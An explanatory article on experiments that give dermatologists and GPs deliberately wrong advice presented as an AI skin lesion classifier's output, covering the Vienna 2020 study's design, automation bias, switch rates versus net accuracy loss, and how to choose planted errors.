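# Deliberately wrong AI advice in skin lesion reader studies: how the experiments are designed and what they show

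## Skin lesion classifiers, reader studies and the reason for planting errors

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes an image of a mole or other mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis, usually with a probability. The clinician still makes the final decision, so the harm from a wrong output depends on how the clinician responds to it. The worry is that a clinician who had the right diagnosis will abandon it after seeing the wrong advice.

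Some researchers study that case by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice presented as the output of an AI system. Such advice is a planted error, as opposed to a natural error, which a real classifier makes by itself.

### What a dermatoscope shows, and the seven diagnoses

The outermost layer of the skin reflects and scatters so much light that the naked eye sees little of what lies below it. In dermoscopy (also called dermatoscopy), a clinician examines the skin through a magnifying, specially lit lens to see below this layer. According to *Diagnostics Using Non-Invasive Technologies in Dermatological Oncology*, the clinician either puts a liquid between skin and lens or uses cross-polarised light. Both reduce the reflection enough to make structures in the epidermis and upper dermis visible. *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*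 reports that shiny white streaks appear only under cross-polarised light, while milia-like cysts, which look like small white dots, usually show up better without it.

A trained reader judges a lesion by its colour and structure. Asymmetry and many colours suggest melanoma, according to *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma*. *Multimodal Non-Invasive Skin Imaging in Dermatology* lists branching vessels and blue-grey ovoid nests among the signs of basal cell carcinoma.

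Much of the work on classifiers uses one public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, described in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018). The images come from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. They are sorted into seven classes, which covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two sites. The table lists the classes and divides them into malignant and benign, as in the Vienna experiment with planted errors, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020).

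| Diagnosis | What it is | Group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment-producing cells; surgery can cure it at an early stage | Malignant | 1,113 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Common cancer that rarely spreads but destroys the tissue around it | Malignant | 514 |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | Non-invasive forms of squamous cell carcinoma, mostly due to sunlight, which may become invasive | Malignant | 327 |
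| Nevus | Mole; a benign growth of pigment cells | Benign | 6,705 |
| Benign keratosis | Seborrheic keratosis ("senile wart"), sun spots, and an inflamed variant that can imitate melanoma | Benign | 1,099 |
| Dermatofibroma | Benign growth or reaction to a minor injury, often with a white patch in the middle | Benign | 115 |
| Vascular lesion | Angiomas and similar lesions, and bleeding into the skin; red or purple | Benign | 142 |

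An experiment on wrong advice needs images whose correct diagnosis is known. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images in the HAM10000 collection. The other labels are based on long follow-up without change, agreement between two experts, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly the resolution of single cells. The collection used these methods only for benign lesions, so every malignant label is confirmed by pathology. The lesions labeled by expert agreement are typical cases, so a study that drew its benign images mainly from them would be an easy test.

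### From an image to class probabilities

The real classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from thousands of labelled images which visual patterns go with which diagnosis. For a new image the network computes one score per class. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into percentages. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, the probability for that class is

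$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{z_j}}$$

In an invented example, a network scores an image of a brown patch on a man's back that pathology has shown to be a melanoma. The scores are 3.0 for melanoma, 1.9 for nevus, 1.2 for benign keratosis, 0 for basal cell carcinoma, −0.5 for actinic keratosis, −1 for dermatofibroma and −2 for vascular lesion. Softmax turns these into 62% for melanoma, 21% for nevus, 10% for benign keratosis and 7% for the other four combined. The percentages always add up to 100, even for an image that shows none of the seven diagnoses. They reflect how strongly one score stands out from the others, so a figure of 62% does not guarantee that the network is right on 62% of such images.

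A program can also just classify a lesion as benign or malignant. For the invented lesion, the probabilities of melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis add up to a 67% probability of malignancy. That may be enough to decide on a biopsy, but it leaves out which cancer the patient might have. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler point out that clinicians may treat melanoma and basal cell carcinoma differently and on different timetables.

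The format also changes what a wrong answer means. A reader choosing among seven classes can mislabel a melanoma in six ways, and one who calls it a basal cell carcinoma has still recognised it as cancer. When the only choices are benign and malignant, every wrong answer means calling a malignant lesion benign or a benign one malignant. Figures for lost diagnoses from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

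### The reader study and its two steps

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images whose true diagnoses the researchers know. Most of the experiments on wrong advice use a two-step design, in which the reader first records a diagnosis without help, then sees the advice and records a final diagnosis.

Suppose a dermatologist is shown the invented lesion in such a study. She first sees the image alone, notices the asymmetry and the mixture of colours, and records "melanoma". The researchers have picked this image for a planted error and swapped the percentages for melanoma and benign keratosis, so the advice that appears next gives 62% to benign keratosis and only 10% to melanoma. She looks again, decides that this could be an inflamed keratosis that resembles melanoma, and records "benign keratosis" as her final answer. The researchers count one switch from correct to wrong.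 If she had kept to melanoma, they would have counted one case of wrong advice resisted. The case could not have counted as either if her first answer had been "nevus", because that answer was already wrong.

Researchers need the reader's first answer, given before the AI's advice appears, to count the errors that the advice caused. Without it, they could not tell those errors from ones the reader would have made anyway.

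Studies differ in how readers record their answers and when they see the advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) replaced the list of diagnoses with a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", which readers set before seeing the advice and could move afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) had dermatologists finish all their images unaided before going through them again with a classifier's output and their own earlier answers on the screen.

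A reader might change an answer just because she has looked twice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their two-step study cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of reconsideration. In the study by Maron and colleagues, dermatologists almost never changed their answer when the classifier agreed with them, which suggests that a second look does little by itself. But agreement also reassures people, so this is weaker evidence than results from a group that looked twice without advice would be.

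Anchoring, in which an early judgement or piece of information sways later judgements, is a further complication. A dermatologist who diagnoses melanoma before seeing the AI's advice may hold to that diagnosis more firmly than one who sees the image and the advice together.

### The concern is older than skin lesion classifiers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to aviation research, from which it passed into work on computer aids for clinical decisions. He identifies an experiment with planted errors by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining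 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy in rating the mammograms fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These effects are large, but Sánchez warns against assuming they would be the same in the clinic. Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often that happens.

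It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine, and some of what is called automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Similarly, in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), by Vodrahalli and colleagues, dermatologists assessing skin lesions responded to advice at about the same rate under either label.

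### Why researchers plant errors

A researcher could simply let a real classifier make its own mistakes and watch what readers do. The difficulty is that a good classifier does not make enough of them. In the study by Maron and colleagues, 12 dermatologists each judged 100 dermoscopic images as melanoma or nevus, of which about 94 per reader survived a quality check. Unaided, the dermatologists were right on 65.0% of images, and the classifier was right on 81.9%. If the two made their errors independently, a dermatologist would be right and the classifier wrong on

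$$0.650 \times (1 - 0.819) \approx 0.12$$

of the images. The observed share was 10%, or about ten images per dermatologist. On average the dermatologists gave up the correct answer in 39% of those cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 56%, which is too wide to be much use for comparing groups of readers or types of advice. A better classifier makes the problem worse. With one that was right 95% of the time, the same dermatologist would have to judge about 300 images to meet ten cases of this kind.

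Chanda and colleagues ran into the same shortage in a study without images, where 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions with help from a language model. Only 48 of the 736 decisions involved a physician who was right and received wrong advice. The physicians dropped the correct answer in 17 of those 48, and Chanda and colleagues call their estimates of harm imprecise. Küper and colleagues made the advice wrong for 5 of 24 images and collected 569 decisions in which a dermatologist who was right received wrong advice. These came from 223 dermatologists, who each made only 24 judgements.

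Mean accuracy also hides how many correct answers readers changed to wrong ones. All 12 dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues became more accurate with the classifier, and their mean accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. Each dermatologist corrected about 11 wrong answers but changed 4 right answers to wrong ones. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 correct ones changed to wrong ones. Mistaking one melanoma for a mole can outweigh the benefit of avoiding several unnecessary mole removals, so a net gain in correct answers is not always an improvement, and mean accuracy doesn't show whether it was one in these studies.

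The researcher also can't choose which images natural errors fall on. If a classifier fails on an odd-looking lesion that people also find hard, a reader who changes her answer may be responding to the difficulty of the image as much as to the advice. With a planted error, the researcher can pick a clear-cut melanoma, choose the wrong diagnosis to attach to it, and show other readers the same image with correct advice, so that only the advice differs.

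Tschandl and colleagues in Vienna had a more practical motive for planting errors. They wanted to simulate a classifier that is given images unlike those it learned from, or one whose input an attacker has tampered with. In their blog post *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler ask whether AI support might do more harm than good. Planting errors gives experimenters control but makes the advice less realistic, since swapping percentages can produce advice that no working classifier would give for that image.

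### How much of the evidence is dermoscopic

Reviews tend to cite these experiments together, although their readers looked at different images. The Vienna experiment and the study by Maron and colleagues used dermoscopic images. Vodrahalli and colleagues took their images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a large public source of dermoscopic images, so these were probably dermoscopic too. The advice in their study came from a real classifier, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later reanalysis, puts its accuracy at 83% on the images shown. Küper and colleagues modelled their task on the same study but describe their images only as "lesion images".

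In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) gave general practitioners pictures of lesions with short patient histories. The paper does not mention dermoscopy when describing the pictures, and 70 per cent of the doctors had not used a dermatoscope in the previous year, so they probably saw ordinary clinical photographs.

| Experiment | What readers saw | Readers | Wrong advice |
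|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues (Vienna) | Dermoscopic images | 155, from novices to experts | Planted; two images per session or two per diagnosis (the wording allows either) |
| Maron and colleagues | Dermoscopic images | 12 dermatologists | Natural; about 17 of 94 images per reader |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Probably dermoscopic images | 37 dermatologists, divided between advice with an AI label and with a human label | Natural; about 17% of images |
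| Küper and colleagues | Lesion images of unstated type | 223 dermatologists | Planted; 5 of 24 images |
| Micocci and colleagues | Probably clinical photographs | 50 general practitioners | Planted; 2 of 10 lesions |
| Chanda and colleagues | Written questions | 46 physicians | Natural; 48 decisions in which the physician had been right |

Only the Vienna experiment is known for certain to have combined dermoscopic images with planted errors. The type of image probably affects how much harm wrong advice does. A clinical photograph doesn't show most of the vessels and pigment structures that a trained reader could use to check the advice, so readers would probably accept wrong advice more easily. None of the six experiments tested this by showing the same lesions in both clinical photographs and dermoscopic images.

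## The 2020 Vienna experiment, step by step

Tschandl and colleagues added the planted errors late in a larger project, which began by asking which form of AI output helps clinicians most. Between May 2019 and January 2020, 302 readers from 41 countries diagnosed dermoscopic images without help and then with one of four kinds of support. Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI showed a percentage for each of the seven diagnoses. Accuracy also rose when readers saw the votes of earlier human readers, but not when the AI showed only a probability of malignancy or showed similar images with known diagnoses.

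The researchers write in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that comments from the journal's reviewers and editor led them to add more scenarios, including one with "rogue" AI. This part ran from 15 January to 18 February 2020 with 155 readers, and used only the seven percentages, which had already proved useful.

### The network and its own errors

The advice came from ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers. Tschandl and colleagues took a version already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs and trained it further on the HAM10000 images. They tested it on the benchmark set of a 2018 competition, 1,511 other dermoscopic images mostly from Vienna and Queensland. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for 52% of these. The set excludes lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so some of the hardest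 cases are missing.

The network's accuracy on the benchmark was 80.3%, and its mean recall was 77.7%. Recall for melanoma is the share of melanomas that the network labels as melanoma, and mean recall is the average across the seven diagnoses. Overall accuracy depends heavily on how well the network recognises nevi, because they made up 57% of the benchmark images that readers saw in the project. Mean recall weights all seven diagnoses equally, although the images included 44 dermatofibromas and 809 nevi. It better reflects what readers saw in this experiment, because the unaltered benchmark images in each batch included one of every diagnosis. The mean recall figure is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 70.3% to 85.1%.

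### The platform and the readers

Readers took part through DermaChallenge, a skin lesion diagnosis game on a website that the Medical University of Vienna developed mainly for phones and tablets. Tschandl and colleagues recruited readers through the mailing lists and social media posts of the International Society of Dermoscopy. Each reader registered with an email address and stated their profession and years of experience with dermoscopy. Of the 155 readers in the part with planted errors, 65 had less than one year of experience and 14 had more than ten.

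People can easily overstate their experience on an open website, so every reader also had to take several screening tests meant to check that their skill matched the experience they had stated. In one test, they assigned one of the seven diagnoses to each of ten cases. In others, they separated melanomas from other lesions, or seborrheic keratoses from everything else. The article gives no pass mark for these tests.

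This way of recruiting reached 155 people in five weeks. But the readers were volunteers who follow a dermoscopy society and were willing to diagnose lesions as a game, so they may respond to advice differently from clinicians whose hospital has just installed a classifier.

### How correct advice became wrong

Tschandl and colleagues began with the network's real output for an image. If the network's top diagnosis was correct, they rearranged the seven percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. They did not change the values themselves, so the display looked like any other.

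The table applies this step to the invented melanoma from the previous section and gives the percentages for all seven diagnoses. The article describes the step as switching the probabilities in one place and shuffling them in another, so the table shows both versions. In both, dermatofibroma is the randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Diagnosis | Network's own output | After swapping two values | After shuffling all seven |
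|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (correct) | 62.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Nevus | 20.8% | 20.8% | 0.4% |
| Benign keratosis | 10.3% | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.1% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Vascular lesion | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

A reader who first answered "melanoma" now sees a high percentage for a harmless growth and a very low one for her own answer. The low percentage for her answer probably matters a good deal. Across the ratings with seven percentages, readers who disagreed with the network's top diagnosis usually kept their own answer only if the network ranked it second or third. They also changed their answer more often when the top diagnosis was far ahead of their own. In the swapped version of the example, the gap is 61 percentage points. If the random draw had picked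 nevus instead, melanoma would have kept 20.8% and second place, and the gap would have been 42 points.

Whichever version Tschandl and colleagues used, the correct diagnosis is equally likely to land in any place from second to seventh. It is second or third on a third of the altered images. On the other two thirds, a reader who chose the correct diagnosis sees it ranked fourth or lower, and readers rarely kept an answer ranked that low. A real classifier that misses a melanoma may well rank it second, so random placement can sway readers more than a natural error would, but it can also produce a diagnosis too implausible to believe.

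The instruction covers only images for which the network's top diagnosis was correct. The article doesn't say whether images the network got wrong could also fill the places reserved for altered advice. If they could, some of the wrong advice counted in this arm came from the network's own errors rather than deliberate changes.

### What a batch contained

One batch contained 17 images. Seven benchmark images, one for each diagnosis, came with the network's unaltered percentages, and two more came with altered percentages. The remaining eight were from an earlier trial in which patients at high risk of skin cancer had photographed their own lesions with a dermoscopic attachment. These eight were used to test separately whether AI support helps with images that patients take themselves. Readers weren't told where any image came from.

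The planted errors made up 2 of the 9 benchmark images, or 22%, and 2 of all 17 images, or 12%. Readers saw more wrong advice than that, because the network also made mistakes of its own. With a mean recall of 77.7%, it should get about 1.6 of the seven unaltered benchmark images wrong. The expected share of wrong advice among the nine benchmark images is therefore

$$\frac{2 + 7 \times (1 - 0.777)}{9} = \frac{3.56}{9} \approx 0.40$$

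The share for the whole batch is harder to estimate. The network correctly diagnosed only 53.9% of all the patients' images, but these included poor photographs and kinds of lesion it had not been trained on, which Tschandl and colleagues removed before showing the images to readers. Its accuracy on the remaining images was presumably between 53.9% and the benchmark figure of 80.3%.

| Images in a batch | Number | Advice | Expected number with wrong advice |
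|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark images, one per diagnosis | 7 | Unaltered | 1.6 |
| Further benchmark images | 2 | Altered | 2 |
| Images taken by patients | 8 | Unaltered | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| Whole batch | 17 | | About 5 to 7 (30% to 43%) |

On the benchmark images, readers saw wrong advice about twice as often as they would have if the network's output had not been altered. A study that reports only the rate of deliberately wrong advice, here 22% or 12%, understates how unreliable the advice was. Readers who notice many errors may stop following the advice, in which case the experiment would underestimate the harm from a system that is rarely wrong.

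All of this assumes two altered images per batch, which is the most natural reading of the article. The wording could also mean two altered images for each of the seven diagnoses. In that case, 14 of the 21 benchmark images would have had planted errors, and about 74% of the advice across all 21 would have been wrong. That would be an odd design for a test of misplaced trust, since readers would soon learn to ignore the advice.

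### The result: a gain of 9.5% became a loss of 6.3%

For each reader, Tschandl and colleagues subtracted the share of correct first answers from the share of correct final answers, separately for images with regular and altered advice. The median reader gained 9.5 percentage points with regular advice and lost 6.3 points with altered advice. For each type of advice, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the readers' changes leaned in one direction. Both *P* values were below one in a hundred billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either change.

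A second look at the image can't easily explain the loss either. The same readers followed the same two-step design for both kinds of advice, in the same sessions, but their accuracy rose with unaltered advice and fell with altered advice. If the second look were responsible, accuracy should have moved in roughly the same direction both times. Mixing the two kinds of advice within a session made this comparison possible and is the best feature of the experiment. The comparison is not perfect, because the two kinds of advice came with different images, but it is hard to think of a difference between the images that would turn a gain into a loss.

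The gain of 9.5 points already includes the harm from natural errors, because regular advice was wrong on roughly a fifth of the images. The two figures therefore compare advice from an ordinary, imperfect network with advice that is wrong every time, rather than right advice with wrong advice.

At least some readers must have completed several batches, because the median loss was 6.3 points and a reader's accuracy on the two altered images in a single batch can change only by 0, 50 or 100 points. Someone who completes eight batches, for instance, sees 16 altered images, so a net loss of one correct answer lowers their accuracy by 6.25 points. The article gives 155 readers for both results, but the groups in its chart for altered advice add up to 152.

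### Why the loss is not a switch rate

It is tempting to conclude that wrong advice made readers abandon 6.3% of their correct diagnoses. The figure doesn't mean that. It is a net change in accuracy, which depends on three quantities: the share $a$ of altered images on which the first answer was right, the correct-to-wrong switch rate $s$, and the share $g$ of wrong first answers that became right in spite of the wrong advice:

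$$\text{net change} = -a\,s + (1 - a)\,g$$

Suppose readers judge 100 altered images and get 64 right at first, close to the unaided accuracy in the earlier part of the project. If they then change six of those answers to wrong ones and correct none of their errors, accuracy falls by six points and the switch rate is 6 out of 64, or 9%. If they change ten right answers to wrong ones and correct four errors, accuracy also falls by six points, but the switch rate is 16%. Readers may correct an error because they notice something new on the second look, or because they see the correct diagnosis in second place in the altered percentages.

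The main text of the article gives neither the switch rate for altered images nor the readers' first-answer accuracy on them. We can't apply the formula directly to the published figure because it is a median over readers. Tschandl and colleagues have released ratings from the project, but their description of the file covers only the four kinds of support and doesn't mention altered advice. Finding the switch rate would probably require asking for the data.

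A later analysis gives some idea of how much the two measures can differ. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice reduced accuracy in a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. This net loss of 7.1 points is similar to the one in Vienna. On average, participants kept 85.1% of the right answers that the advice contradicted, so the switch rate was about 15%, or about twice the net loss. The data probably come from the experiment with 223 dermatologists described earlier, because there too 51.0% of first answers were right in the cases where the advice was wrong.

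For the same reason, the Vienna figure can't be compared with the 39% switch rate that Maron and colleagues report. The Vienna figure also includes images that readers had already got wrong, where they couldn't switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Trust and vulnerability

Tschandl and colleagues concluded that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. They explained that readers have to trust the advice to benefit from it, and that this trust makes them vulnerable when the advice is wrong.

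The first claim follows fairly directly from the data, at least for groups of readers. The second is an interpretation, because the experiment measured changes in diagnosis, not the reasons for them. A reader may change her answer because she trusts the network, because she was guessing anyway, or because the advice drew her attention to a feature she had missed. If trust explains the changes, the readers who gain most from correct advice should also lose most from wrong advice. The article does not report that comparison.

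*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports that, in a task about art, non-expert participants who lost less accuracy to misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the advice was correct. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. People who resisted wrong advice often resisted advice in general. The corresponding associations in the dermatology task were weaker, which partly fits the Vienna explanation but also leaves open the possibility that some clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

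### What two altered images per batch can support

The 155 readers made more than 310 judgements with altered advice, since each batch included two and some readers completed several batches. Assuming unaided accuracy of 64%, at least about 200 of these judgements started from a correct diagnosis. That is more than enough to establish whether readers as a group lost accuracy, as Tschandl and colleagues set out to do, and they did.

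This is far too little data to draw conclusions about an individual reader. Losing one correct diagnosis in a batch lowers a reader's score by 50 points, even if the reader was just careless once, so the score can't be used to decide who needs training.

The figures for separate diagnoses would also be weak, because 310 judgements spread evenly over seven diagnoses come to about 44 each, perhaps 28 of them with a correct first answer. The most clinically important harm occurs when a reader recognises a melanoma and then relabels it as benign. The overall loss of 6.3 points doesn't measure how often that happened, because it counts a change from dermatofibroma to vascular lesion, both benign, the same as a change from melanoma to nevus.

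Every reader also received about the same proportion of wrong advice, so the experiment can't show how the loss of accuracy depends on that proportion. If only one image in 100 were altered, readers might trust the advice more and lose more accuracy on that image, or they might dismiss a single absurd suggestion as a glitch. To find out, researchers would have to assign readers to different error rates.

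### Later experiments with dermoscopic images

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the Vienna manipulation on images known to be dermoscopic. Several studies are similar but do not alter the classifier's predictions.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports the reader study with the most similar setting. The study used DermaChallenge and the same pool of 1,511 benchmark images to test a newer model, and its 41 readers saw the images in batches of ten. The researchers ranked readers by their scores in three introductory levels of the game rather than by self-reported years of experience, which people can overstate. Repeating the altered-advice arm on this platform would require little more than rearranging the percentages.

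*Diagnostic performance of human-artificial intelligence (AI) collaboration in teledermoscopy* (Nätterdahl, Krakowski and colleagues) used 1,597 referrals from routine care, each with dermoscopic images. Its 21 assessors, two thirds of whom had more than eight years of experience, diagnosed each case first without and then with a tool that distinguishes eight classes. When they disagreed with the tool, they corrected 41% of their wrong diagnoses and overturned 15% of their correct ones. The tool must be wrong when it disagrees with a correct diagnosis, so the 15% is in effect the rate at which assessors switched from correct to wrong when the tool made a natural error. These switches don't show up in the averages. Sensitivity for malignant lesions went from 80% to 81% and specificity from 90% to 91%, and the poster concludes that there was no sign of deterioration.

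The 15% and the Vienna loss would be hard to compare even if both were switch rates, because *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) links classifiers' natural errors to dermoscopic images that experts also find ambiguous.

A third approach is to select natural errors in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed dermoscopic images to 418 lay people in the United Kingdom, along with a real network's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the regions that influenced the prediction. Each participant saw 15 cases, including at least one confident mistake, one false alarm and one missed melanoma. This gives researchers some control over the errors without inventing any. But participants only rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. They made no diagnoses of their own, so the study could not test whether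 wrong advice would lead them to abandon one. Their trust did not become better matched to the network's performance over the 15 cases. If clinicians learn as slowly, readers in Vienna would have had little chance to work out within one 17-image batch that the advice was unusually poor.

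## Preparing the wrong advice: which cases, which wrong answer, how often and what readers are told

The Vienna researchers chose the wrong diagnosis at random, which was enough to show that faulty advice lowers accuracy. To answer a narrower question, such as how often general practitioners (GPs) would send a patient with melanoma home, researchers need to choose the lesions, wrong answers and instructions more deliberately. Each of these choices affects how much harm they find.

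### Random or hand-picked cases

If researchers draw the images for wrong advice at random from a large pool, they can generalise the result to that pool. They also can't favour lesions on which readers are easy to sway. The drawback is that some images add little to the estimate of the switch rate, because most readers misdiagnose them unaided.

A random draw also brings in lesions whose "correct" diagnosis is debatable. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured the effect of such cases using 50 knee images and errors the classifier made itself, not planted ones. Readers' over-reliance on the classifier was 15.6% across all 50 images, but 11.4% after the researchers removed 23 ambiguous ones. The way the researchers labelled the ambiguous images also changed which kind of error was most common. Of the 354 cases of over-reliance when these images were counted as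 healthy, 247 were accepted false alarms, whereas all 533 cases were accepted misses when the images were counted as diseased.

Hand-picking avoids these problems but makes the result depend on a few lesions and on the person who chose them. A reasonable compromise is to set criteria in advance, such as a diagnosis confirmed by pathology and an unaided accuracy of at least 60% in a pilot, and draw at random from the images that meet them.

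### Two hand-picked errors and 50 general practitioners

Micocci and colleagues picked all their cases by hand. They showed each GP ten lesions in random order, with a short history giving details such as the patient's age, changes in the lesion and any bleeding. The GP chose one of seven diagnoses and one of four management plans, and rated their confidence. They then saw the assessment of a fictitious AI tool and could revise all three answers. The tool was right on five everyday cases and three uncertain ones. It was wrong on the other two, a melanoma it labelled benign and a benign lesion it labelled melanoma.

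Correct diagnoses on those two lesions fell from 46% to 22%. The table gives the figures for each lesion.

| | Melanoma labelled benign | Benign lesion labelled melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, before and after the advice | 60%, then 34% | 32%, then 10% |
| Correct management, before and after | 76%, then 46% | 32%, then 4% |
| Mean confidence, before and after | 62.5%, then 64% | 58.5%, then 67% |

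The percentages mean that 30 of the 50 GPs recognised the melanoma at first and 17 diagnosed it correctly at the end, so at least 13 of the 30 abandoned a correct answer. On the benign lesion, at least 11 of the 16 who were right at first did the same. The true numbers could be higher, because any GP who switched from a wrong answer to the right one would offset one who switched the other way.

The management figures are closer to what would happen to a patient. Before the advice, 38 GPs managed the melanoma correctly and 30 diagnosed it correctly, probably because a GP who mistakes a melanoma for another skin cancer will still refer the patient urgently. After the advice, 23 managed it correctly. A study that recorded only diagnoses would miss the difference between diagnosis and management.

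The benign lesion was a poor choice for measuring how often wrong advice makes GPs abandon a correct diagnosis. Only 16 of the 50 GPs got it right unaided, compared with 68% correct answers on the everyday benign cases, so the other 34 had no correct diagnosis to abandon.

The abstract also says that only 10% of the GPs were able to disagree correctly with the wrong advice. This looks inconsistent with the 22% of final diagnoses that were correct, but the two percentages count different things. The 22% is a share of 100 answers, two from each GP. The 10% is a share of GPs, five out of 50, whose score on an index was above zero. The appendix to the article by Micocci and colleagues bases the index on signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. In its usual form the index is

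$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The appendix defines a hit as an answer that was wrong before the advice and right after it, and a false response as one that was right before and wrong after.

These definitions don't suit the question well. A GP who diagnosed both lesions correctly and ignored the tool both times has no hits, because there was nothing to correct, and might not score above zero. Each GP saw only two lesions, so the rates can only be 0, a half, 1 or undefined, and $z$ is infinite at 0 and 1. The article doesn't explain how the researchers handled this. It would be wrong to conclude that 90% of GPs always gave in, because at least 17 gave a correct final diagnosis against the tool's advice on the melanoma alone.

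Three of the nine authors worked for Skin Analytics, a company that develops AI for detecting skin cancer, and declared non-financial competing interests. According to the article, they provided resources and two other authors did the analysis. A seller of such tools wouldn't obviously want the main finding, but the connection is relevant to the conclusion that well-designed AI could relieve pressure on dermatology departments.

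### A random wrong diagnosis or a plausible one

Drawing the wrong diagnosis at random, as in Vienna, requires no clinical judgement, but it spends many trials on errors that matter little. Three of the seven diagnoses are malignant and four benign. If each diagnosis supplies the same number of altered images, the share of wrong advice that turns a cancer into something harmless is

$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

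False alarms make up another 29%. The remaining 43% replace one benign diagnosis with another or one cancer with another.

The alternative is a diagnosis that people do confuse with the right one. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, physicians made mistakes even on images that every neural network had classified correctly, mainly by confusing look-alikes such as nevus and melanoma. Swapping the network's first and second choices is a simple way to produce a plausible error. For the invented melanoma in the earlier sections, the altered advice would then give nevus 62% and melanoma 21%.

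Plausible errors probably do more harm. In the study of written dermatology questions by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether the sources cited by the language model supported its answer. When the model's answer contradicted a physician's correct answer and no source seemed to support the model, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the model, they kept it in only 8 of 23. This difference is very large, though some of it may arise because the physicians judged the support themselves, and those already leaning towards the model's answer may have read the sources more generously.

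An absurd error can also affect the rest of the session, because a reader who sees "dermatofibroma" next to an obvious melanoma may start to doubt all the later advice. To measure how much plausibility matters, a researcher could give half the readers a random wrong diagnosis and the other half a plausible one for the same images.

### False alarm or missed cancer

Readers know that missing a melanoma is worse than an unnecessary referral, so they might reject reassuring advice more readily than alarming advice. British GPs have another reason to accept a false alarm, because national guidance is to refer a patient urgently if the probability of cancer is 3% or more.

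The results from Micocci and colleagues fit this idea, since the GPs abandoned a larger share of their correct diagnoses after the false alarm than after the missed melanoma. But each type of error was tested on only one lesion, so the difference could just as well come from the lesions themselves.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same images for both missed cases and false alarms. Lay people decided whether samples of simulated tissue showed a fictitious disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the ten with one particular mix of cells. A majority of dark cells meant disease for half the participants and health for the other half, so the AI's wrong advice on the same samples was a missed case for some and a false alarm for others.

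In the second of Vicente and Matute's three experiments, participants who had not been warned about AI errors misclassified 35% of the samples the AI got wrong when its error was a false alarm and 24% when it was a missed case. The overall effect of error direction was not statistically significant in either the second or the third experiment, although it came close in the third (*P* = 0.06). Vicente and Matute note that lay people classifying coloured cells may not weigh the two errors as physicians would. It remains unclear whether the direction of the error matters to clinicians.

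False alarms can mislead readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

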